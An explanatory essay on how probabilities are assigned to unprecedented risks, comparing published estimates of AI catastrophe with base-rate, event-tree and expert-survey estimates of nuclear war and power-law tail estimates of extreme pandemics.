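# Assigning probabilities to unprecedented risks

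## The question and what a probability can mean

An unprecedented risk is the possibility of an event that has never happened, such as a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity or a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies deciding how much to spend on preventing such events often want a probability for them, and researchers, forecasters and executives supply one. Some count similar past events. Others build physical models, argue step by step from premises about how a technology will develop, or ask experts for their judgement. Philosophers, statisticians and forecasters disagree about what the resulting numbers mean and how far decision-makers can rely on them.

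Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four AI models gave a median forecast of 0.47% for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a panel of human experts gave 0.3%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10%. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, as saying that, without a deliberate slowdown, humanity's chance of being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is about that of a coin toss.

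The highest of these figures is more than a hundred times the lowest. If two engineers disagreed that much about how often a pump fails, they could run a few thousand pumps and count the failures. Nobody can run that kind of test on the years up to 2030, which happen only once, so we should first ask what kind of claim these people are making, and then who is right.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

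An urn holds 100 balls, 30 red and 70 white. Someone draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back, shakes the urn and draws again. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles near 30%. This is a frequency probability, the share of similar cases in which an event occurs over a long run. It depends on the urn and the way of drawing, not on what anyone believes, and a doubter can check it by drawing repeatedly. In about 19 of every 20 runs of 1,000 draws, between 270 and 330 of the draws will be red.

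No long run of 2030s exists, so the figures for AI must be something else. They are subjective probabilities, or credences: degrees of belief that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The AI models' forecasts have the same form, a number for a single event with no count of similar events behind it.)

The urn also provides a way to measure a degree of belief. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers to bet on rain if 5 of the balls are red, and on the urn if 90 are. At some number in between, she has no preference. If that number is 35, her credence in rain is 0.35. Because both bets pay the same prize, her need for money and her taste for gambling do not affect the comparison.

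Bets also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. If her credence were 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, she would think $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and also for one that pays $100 if it stays dry. Buying both would cost her $120 and return $100 whatever the weather. To avoid a sure loss of this kind, her two credences have to add up to 1. This is a weak requirement, because a person who puts the probability of human extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 and a person who puts it at 0.9 can both meet it.

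The betting test also fails for the worst outcomes. Someone who won $100 by betting on extinction would be dead and unable to use the money. Anyone choosing between that bet and a bet on drawing the single red ball from an urn should therefore choose the urn, even if she thinks extinction is likely. We can only ask her whether extinction seems more or less likely than drawing red, and she has no money at stake to give her a reason to answer carefully.

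### Choosing the cases to compare

A credence can still start from a count of past cases. To estimate the probability that a particular 19-year-old driver will make a claim this year, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have made claims. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the one at hand are the reference class, and how often the event occurred in that class is the base rate.

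Suppose 4% of the insurer's customers claim in a year, compared with 12% of those under 21 and 5% of those under 21 who live in the country and drive very little. The young man belongs to all three classes, so his probability of claiming could be 4%, 12% or 5%, depending on which class the insurer uses. The narrowest class resembles him most, but it has the fewest drivers. If it has only 40, one extra claim raises the base rate by 2.5 percentage points.

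An insurer can manage this problem because it sells thousands of policies, and if it chooses its reference classes badly, it learns this by losing money on claims. Choosing a reference class for an AI catastrophe is much harder. The base rate of killing a tenth of humanity is zero among new technologies, but the rate of disaster is much higher among species that met a more capable competitor. Neither class contains anything very like AI, and there will be no repeated outcomes to show which was the better choice.

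### Chance and ignorance

Two people can hold the same credence for different reasons. One draws from an urn she knows is half red and half white. The other knows that a friend secretly tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the urn with only red balls or only white ones. Each should give a credence of 0.5 to drawing red. Suppose each draws a red ball and puts it back. The first person's credence that the next ball will be red should still be 0.5, while the second person's should now be 1.

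The first person faces aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. The second faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, in this case about the contents of the urn. More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

Real risks mix chance and ignorance. Whether a tired officer believes a false missile warning on a given night is close to chance. Whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that would turn against their makers is mostly a fact that nobody yet knows. A single discovery may greatly change a credence that rests mainly on such ignorance, but a listener can't tell this from "50%" alone. The economist Frank Knight made a sharper distinction, between measurable risk and uncertainty for which no well-founded probability is available.

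### How evidence should move a credence

The probability that a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is the prior. Bayes's theorem gives the probability she should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. To compare two rival hypotheses, it is easier to work with odds:

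odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Urn A holds 80 red balls and 20 white, and urn B holds 20 red and 80 white. Someone picks an urn by a fair coin toss, so the prior odds of A against B are 1 to 1. They draw a red ball from it. Red is four times as likely from A as from B (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8 for A. The first formula gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

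If half the balls of each colour in both urns have a stripe, and the red ball turns out to be striped, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because a stripe is just as likely from A as from B (the ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1). Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged, even if it is striking and fits one of them well. Similarly, a pessimist may point to the growing abilities of AI systems, but an optimist who expected the same growth, and also expected people to stay in control, has no reason to change their estimate.

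The theorem also shows how little we can learn when a deadline passes without the predicted event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% probability to a catastrophe by the end of 2030, another gives it 0.5%, and it does not happen. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 50% and the second 99.5%, a ratio of about 2. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favor the second by odds of about 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If the forecasts had been 5% and 0.5%, the ratio would be only 1.05, and the observer's view should barely change.

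### Which catastrophe, and by when

That calculation assumed that both forecasts were of the same event. Published figures are often for different events, which explains some of their spread.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, which is the threshold the Forecasting Research Institute uses on its dashboard. Extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. If such a regime killed few people, it would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Extinction is both, so anyone who gives it a 3% probability must give each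 of the others at least 3%.

Other sources set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Even within a single panel, estimates can differ widely depending on the threshold. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For one that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the figure was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

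Much of the public discussion uses the term P(doom), an informal name for someone's subjective probability of an AI catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on forecasting Harford describes, requires a forecast to have a deadline and an objective measure of what counts as the event, but many P(doom) figures have neither.

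The best-known figure of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. At a public event in September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked him for his P(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term and then put the chance "that things go really, really badly" at 25%. In the quoted remarks, he gave no date and did not define the bad outcome. Others interpreted the figure in different ways. Axios explained P(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number in its headline to job losses and security risks. Fortune (2026) added in brackets that the future in question was "our existence". The Forecasting Research Institute, linking to the Axios report, restated the answer as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

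Amodei's other statements narrow the meaning only a little. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". According to CEOInterviews.AI's summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse. Billions of people could survive a collapse. He probably has a broad class of very bad outcomes in mind, so it would be a mistake to cite his 25% as an estimate of extinction.

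Different time periods can distort a comparison just as badly. Fortune reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within thirty years, while Faisal reports his estimate as 10% within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, and 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, three times as much.

Reports of a forecast also tend to drop its conditions. Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate assumes no substantial slowdown, but the Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits that assumption. The conditional and overall probabilities can differ considerably. Someone who gives disaster a 50% probability without a slowdown and 10% with one, and who thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, has an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%.

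### Degrees of precedent

Risks can be unprecedented to different degrees. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, and in that sense such a war is as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe. But some of its components have precedents. People have seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities in 1945, watched leaders handle crises between nuclear powers, and recorded false alarms in warning systems. Pandemics have come closer to killing a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people by Grey and Segerie's figures, or roughly 3% to 6% of everyone then alive.

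AI also has a record, though a thinner one. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and Harford mentions a recent AI-powered break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has yet observed an AI system that people tried and completely failed to stop. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Someone estimating the risk of nuclear war can use observed rates for part of the calculation but has to guess the rest, such as how often a false alarm would lead to a launch and how far the war would then spread. Estimating AI risk means guessing more of the calculation, including the step that affects the answer most.

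## Nuclear war: estimates from the record since 1945

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, including in any of the 81 calendar years from 1946 to 2026. The base rate is therefore 0 out of 81, but the probability can still be above zero, just as a coin that lands tails twice can still have a heads side. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a probability from a run of zeros.

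### Eighty-one years without use

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the oldest method, the rule of succession. It treats each year as a draw from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, where red means nuclear use. Before the first draw, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If red has come up s times in n draws, the probability of red on the next draw is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

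With s = 0 and n = 81, this is 1/83, or 1.2% a year.

The result follows from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the prior weight of each possible annual rate p by (1 − p)⁸¹, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at that rate. A rate of 10% a year keeps about one five-thousandth of its weight, while a rate of 0.1% keeps 92%. The average rate under the new weights is 1/83.

Before any evidence, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, which is an odd starting point. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 1. The formula becomes (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), and the estimate falls to 0.6% a year. The whole difference comes from the choice of prior, since the evidence is the same.

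We can avoid choosing a prior by asking which annual rates would make 81 years without a nuclear war very surprising. At 3.7% a year, the chance of such a run is just under 5%. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials without an event, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n. The rule gives no lower limit above zero.

The record is therefore good evidence against high rates, but it is little help in distinguishing between low ones. If the true rate were 1% a year, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44%. If it were 0.01%, the probability would be 99%. Someone who started with even odds on these two rates should now favour the lower one by only 2.2 to 1, even though the rates differ by a factor of 100.

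All these figures leave out 1945. If we count it, nuclear weapons were used in one year out of 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the earlier estimate. The case for leaving it out is that the United States was then the only country with the bomb and had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

### From one year to a hundred

If the rate is exactly 1.2% every year, the chance of a century without nuclear use is (82/83)¹⁰⁰, or 30%, so the chance of at least one use is 70%. But 1.2% is an average over many possible rates. If we include that uncertainty, the chance of m more years without nuclear use, after n such years, is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). With n = 81 and m = 100, this is 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of at least one use in the next hundred years falls to 55%.

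A simpler case shows why the two answers differ. Suppose the annual rate is either 0 or 2.4%, with equal probability. The probability of nuclear use next year is then 1.2%, which compounds to 70% over a century. But the safe world has no nuclear use in that century and the dangerous one has a 91% chance of it, so the overall probability is only about 46%. Much of the risk in the dangerous world is the risk of a second or third use, which doesn't raise the probability of at least one.

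Compounding a fixed 1.2% a year ignores that the estimate should fall as years pass without a nuclear war, since each such year is some evidence that the rate is low. After another hundred of them, Laplace's rule would give 0.5%.

With the Jeffreys prior, the probability of nuclear war over a century is 46% if we treat the annual rate as fixed and 33% if we account for our uncertainty about it. The same 81 years can therefore support estimates from 33% to 70%, and so far we have assumed that those years are representative of the years to come.

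### Why the years are a poor sample

These formulas treat each year as an independent draw with the same probability. In 1946 one country had a few atomic bombs. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, some on missiles that can reach their targets in minutes. The Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact no longer exist, while NATO has expanded. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), Barrett noted that the American and Russian arsenals had shrunk since their Cold War peaks and that neither country was actively threatening the other with war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that description outdated.

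One response is to count only the years that resemble the present, but this raises the reference class problem again. Starting in 1975, when the present American and Russian warning systems and launch procedures were roughly in place, leaves 52 years, and Laplace's rule gives 1.9%. If a new era began in 2022, the record has only five years without nuclear war, and the rule gives 14%. That figure is high because the record is short, and the rule doesn't account for how tense or calm those years were.

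The years are also not independent, because tension lasts from one year to the next, and much of the danger falls in a few short periods. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years he considers, but only 0.13% of the time. If the danger lies mostly in crises, we have a handful of observations rather than 81. If we count only the 1962 crisis, which passed without nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear use in the next crisis like it, mostly because of the rule's prior. The record also has a selection effect, since nobody would be left to count the years after a war that killed everyone.

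Hellman nevertheless uses a constant rate for the future, arguing that nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come. This is reasonable for a long-run average, but the average is a poor guide to any particular year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With one bullet in six chambers, that would be a rise from about 1% a year to 17%.

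### Near misses and chains of events

Hellman gets more out of the record by looking at how close each year came to disaster. He compares the years to coin tosses that have all come up tails. A coin that once balanced on its edge before falling is more worrying than one that always landed flat. He also gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash that month began with a burst tyre and a punctured tank.

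Analysts use an event tree to turn near misses into a probability. The tree starts with an event that could lead to disaster and branches wherever the situation could either end or escalate. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch, each conditional on the steps before it, gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) did this for a single branch, a crisis over Cuba that leads to full-scale nuclear war. He explained the inputs in lecture notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012):

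| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| It becomes a crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did, in 1962 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement, drawing on participants' statements |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two judgements. He puts no range on the steps that rest on history, though he accepts that crises could come half or twice as often as he assumes. The historical steps also require judgement about which events to count. The three starting events are the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the dispute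 over American missile defences in Eastern Europe. A historian with a stricter or looser standard could easily have counted one event or six.

The estimate for nuclear use depends heavily on whose odds we accept for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman sets Bundy's figure aside because Bundy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but Kennedy did not know these things either. Including Bundy's figure lowers the bottom of Hellman's final range from 0.02% to 0.002%. It is also unclear whether either man meant nuclear war or any war with the Soviet Union.

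Near misses can provide very little data. During the 1999 Kosovo crisis, a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that a general in his place would have agreed with the order, based on a sample of two generals, one of whom agreed.

A near miss is a reason to raise our estimate, because it shows that the early steps towards disaster happen, but also a reason to lower it, because something stopped the later ones. A long list of false alarms that officers correctly dismissed could mean that the world has been lucky many times or that the checks work. Andrew Bennett points out that governments keep some close calls secret, so the known cases can only establish a minimum number.

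### False alarms

Proper statistics exist for one kind of near miss, the false alarm. Between 1977 and 1983 the United States published how often its warning systems wrongly indicated a missile attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses these figures to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack.

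In the American procedure, officers call a first conference to check a signal from one type of sensor, such as a satellite. If a second type, such as radar, confirms the signal, they call a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the apparent attack arrives. Barrett and colleagues arranged these steps in a fault tree, a method also used for nuclear reactors, which works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They assumed that the Russian procedure is similar. They also assumed that a single unresolved signal could be enough to reach the leader in a crisis.

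The data cover the early steps. There were between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Crises are much rarer, and the paper uses a range of 0 to 6% a year for them, with 2% as the most likely value, taken from Hellman. There was almost no data on how often an alarm would reach the leader, or how often the leader would then launch. The only case the paper identifies of a leader considering an immediate response was in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket and President Yeltsin did not launch.

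For these last steps they used the assumption behind Laplace's rule, that every probability is equally likely before any evidence is considered. Applied to one false alarm and no launch, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that a leader would launch next time. This may be the best a formula can do with a single case, but the result is very weak evidence of what presidents would do.

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from their ranges. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. As a check, they noted that 37 years without such a war are hard to reconcile with an annual rate above about 8%. Their estimates pass this check, but so would almost any plausible estimate.

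The model's risk estimate also depends heavily on the prior, so halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimate. With fewer past alarms that stopped early, there is less evidence that alarms usually do, so the formula gives each one a higher chance of reaching the leader.

The authors compare their median with Hellman's overall estimate of about 1% a year. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they used his crisis rate and his figure covers nuclear war from all causes, while theirs covers only mistaken launches. They acknowledge that the crisis rate is probably too high for the period after the Cold War, and that their false-alarm data were already about thirty years old.

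### Estimating the danger of the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of nuclear war in the 66 years after 1945 was 61%, or 2.1% a year if all the risk fell within the 44 years of the Cold War. He added up the risk from three routes: a crisis, a false alarm or accident, and a large conventional war that turns nuclear. The estimate already takes into account that no nuclear war happened, so it is best read as the chance of one if history could be run again.

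To estimate the risk from crises, Lundgren started from the same two opinions as Hellman but kept both. He averaged the midpoint of Kennedy's range, 41.7%, with Bundy's 1% and got 21.3%. A geometric mean of the same two numbers would be 6.5%. He then updated on the Cuban crisis having passed without war, and assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as that one. The result was a 14.3% chance of nuclear war from crises.

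For accidents and false alarms, he began with a published list of twenty American mishaps, doubled it to allow for Soviet secrecy, and gave more weight to false warnings of a missile attack. That produced about 100 units of risk, with one case in which someone had mistaken a mishap for an enemy attack. He combined this with his guesses about how leaders would have reacted, and put the chance of nuclear war from mishaps at 34.9%.

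The single case occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake by the Soviet command because its procedures should have led Petrov to report an attack. One could just as well count it as a false alarm that a human check caught. Without the incident, the estimated risk from mishaps falls from 34.9% to 14.6%.

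The record of conventional wars is longer. Lundgren took a rate of 2.5% a year for general wars among the great powers, based on two in the 80 years of relative peace between 1855 and 1945. He put a Jeffreys prior on how far nuclear weapons deter such wars, and assumed that 65% of those that still occurred would turn nuclear. Conventional wars turning nuclear added 19%. Halving or doubling ten of his assumptions lowered his estimate from 61% to 16% when every change reduced the risk, and raised it to 95% when every change increased the risk.

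### Asking experts

Much of the judgement in these models is the modellers' own. Surveys collect judgements from more people. In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 security specialists and received 85 replies, reported in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%, and the mean was 29%. One person answered zero and four answered 100%. Lugar warned that this was not a scientific poll. Nearly four-fifths of the respondents thought terrorists more likely than a government to carry out such an attack, so these estimates mostly do not concern war between states.

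No attack came. That is consistent with a 20% forecast, but some individual forecasts from the period look much worse. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear attack worst case reality*, the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of nineteen years without one is about 1.4%.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of nuclear experts. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

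The estimates are easier to compare as annual rates:

| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any wartime use | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Any wartime use | 0.6% |
| Hellman (2008) | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch by mistake | 0.9% (median) |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% |
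| Lugar | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% (from the median) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single weapon used against a ship at sea would count in the Laplace's rule estimate but not in the one by Williams and colleagues. The size of the event does not explain all of the difference, however. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is slightly more per year than the 2024 group gave for a catastrophe about eighty times smaller.

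The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review of such methods requested by Congress, gives no estimate of its own. It says there is little direct evidence from which to calculate a probability, and that analysts often have only expert opinion. It also lists seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including a deliberate first strike, an unauthorised launch and a third party drawing others in. Barrett and colleagues modelled mainly one of the seven, a launch on false information.

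The committee thought that relative risks might be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and the studies above support this. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but the median expert thought a package of six policies would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would reduce it by 42%. Barrett and colleagues found that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk of a mistaken launch would fall by about two-thirds. A reader who thinks their 0.9% estimate is far too high can still take this comparison seriously, although it also depends on the model's structure.

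### From nuclear use to a global catastrophe

None of these annual figures is the probability of a global catastrophe, which would mean about 800 million deaths today. To estimate that, we also need the chance that the first use grows into a large war and the chance that a large war kills that many people. History can't help us estimate either chance, because the bombs of 1945 destroyed two cities in a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and they had no noticeable effect on the world's climate.

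Most of the deaths in the worst scenarios come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests. To estimate these deaths, researchers have to model how many weapons fall on which cities, how much burns, how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft, how far temperatures drop, how crops respond, and whether governments share food. The National Academies committee considered the immediate deaths and injuries fairly well understood, but not the fires or the effects on climate. The social and political consequences were harder still to estimate.

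Whether a nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe can depend on whether it causes a nuclear winter. Lundgren considers a Cold War nuclear war that kills 300 million people without a nuclear winter and 3 billion with one. The average world population in the dangerous years he used was 3.9 billion, so the war would have killed about 8% of humanity in the first case and 77% in the second. By the 10% threshold, only the second is a global catastrophe. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan, which have about 300 nuclear weapons between them, kills up to a billion people worldwide by disrupting agriculture. If those studies are right, even a regional war could be a global catastrophe.

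Suppose the chance of any nuclear use is 1.2% a year, the chance that it grows into full-scale war is 10% to 50% (Hellman's range), and the chance that such a war kills a tenth of humanity is 10% to 90%. Multiplying these gives a 0.012% to 0.54% chance per year of a war that deadly, a 45-fold range even though we treated the starting figure as exact.

Estimating the probability of extinction requires more than estimating the probability of war. Barrett and colleagues mention extinction as a possible result of a war between the United States and Russia, but give no probability. Lundgren assumes in his most severe calculation that war and nuclear winter kill 80% of the world's population, which would have left nearly 800 million people alive. An estimate of extinction would have to account for what happens to those survivors, including people in remote places with their own food supply, during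 a period of cold that recent research suggests could last a decade or more.

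## Pandemics: estimates extended beyond recorded outbreaks

Epidemics, unlike nuclear wars, have happened hundreds of times. Most killed thousands of people and a few killed tens of millions. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to the sizes of past epidemics and use its tail, the part that covers rare, very large events, to estimate how often a larger epidemic should occur.

Human extinction from disease has no precedent, but a global catastrophe may have one. The influenza of 1918 killed less than a tenth of humanity, but *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists two plagues that killed a larger share. By its central estimates, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed 62.5 million of the 213 million people alive, and the Black Death in the fourteenth killed 137.5 million of 392 million. The figures are rough (estimates for the first plague run from 25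 to 100 million), but two such events in about 2,450 years would be a base rate of 0.08% a year. Today's rate could be lower because we have antibiotics, or higher because travelers can carry an infection across an ocean in a few hours.

### Fitting the tail

Researchers often describe the tail with a power law. For epidemics above some threshold size u, the share that reach size x or more is:

(u / x)^α

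Each tenfold increase in size makes an epidemic rarer by the same factor, 10^α. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, so very large epidemics are more common. Human height has no heavy tail, since no adult is ten times as tall as another.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, fitted a curve with a power-law tail to epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments cut many later epidemics short. Their dataset has 395 epidemics, with death tolls for 182 of them. To compare these 182 across centuries, they calculated each one's intensity, which is the number of deaths per year as a share of the world population.

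The exponent was 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times as rare. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand each year it lasted. On the fitted curve, about 1 epidemic in 280 is at least that intense.

The annual probability also depends on how many epidemics begin each year, which varied ninefold over the period. At the rate for 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 has a probability of 0.11% a year, or once in 879 years. At the rate around 1918, the probability was 0.55% a year. An epidemic like COVID-19, which had killed about 2.5 million people a year by official counts at the time of the study, has an estimated probability of 0.78% a year, or once in 129 years. Without lockdowns and contact tracing, COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people. Marani and colleagues estimate a 17% chance of an epidemic that severe over a hundred-year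 lifetime, or 44% if new diseases start to emerge three times as often.

These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. Marani and colleagues originally gave 400 years for the 1918 influenza, 59 years for COVID-19 and a lifetime chance of 38%. The journal published its *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) nineteen months later. The corrected estimate for the 1918 influenza, 879 years, is far outside the original 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. That interval allowed for errors of up to 50% in the historical death tolls, but not for model error, the possibility that the calculation itself was wrong.

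No epidemic in the dataset was more intense than that of 1918, so estimating how often a more intense one would occur requires extending the curve beyond the data. The extended curve implies that an epidemic killing a tenth of humanity within a year would occur about once every 6,800 years. In a 2021 conference abstract that predates the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur once in less than 12,000 years.

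If we extend the corrected curve further, an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year should occur about once in 35,000 years. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so at that rate we would expect five or six such epidemics by now. None has happened, which is a good reason to doubt that the curve keeps the same shape that far out. It doesn't prove the curve wrong, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, where diseases spread less easily.

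### Why the average is unreliable

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths, and without it the mean falls to 3 million. A single future pandemic could raise the mean by as much.

This instability affects arguments about spending. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely cited estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, adjusted for population growth. The 1918 influenza alone raises that average almost tenfold.

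More data may not help, because the exponent is so low. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/1.62, or about 0.62. At this exponent, epidemics ten times as large are only about four times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the one before. If sizes had no limit, the average would be infinite, and the mean of any sample would tend to grow as more epidemics were added.

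A disease can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb rescaled death tolls to put the world population of 7.7 billion at infinity, fitted the tail on the new scale and converted the result back. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, they estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. They call their estimate the shadow mean because it includes events that could happen but haven't yet.

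Cirillo and Taleb's exponent is close to the 0.71 that Marani and colleagues found. Both papers find a heavy tail and differ mainly in how they use it. Marani and colleagues calculate return periods with fairly narrow intervals. Cirillo and Taleb argue that averages and single estimates are a poor basis for policy, and that governments should prepare for the extremes, as the Netherlands does by building dykes for the highest seas rather than average ones.

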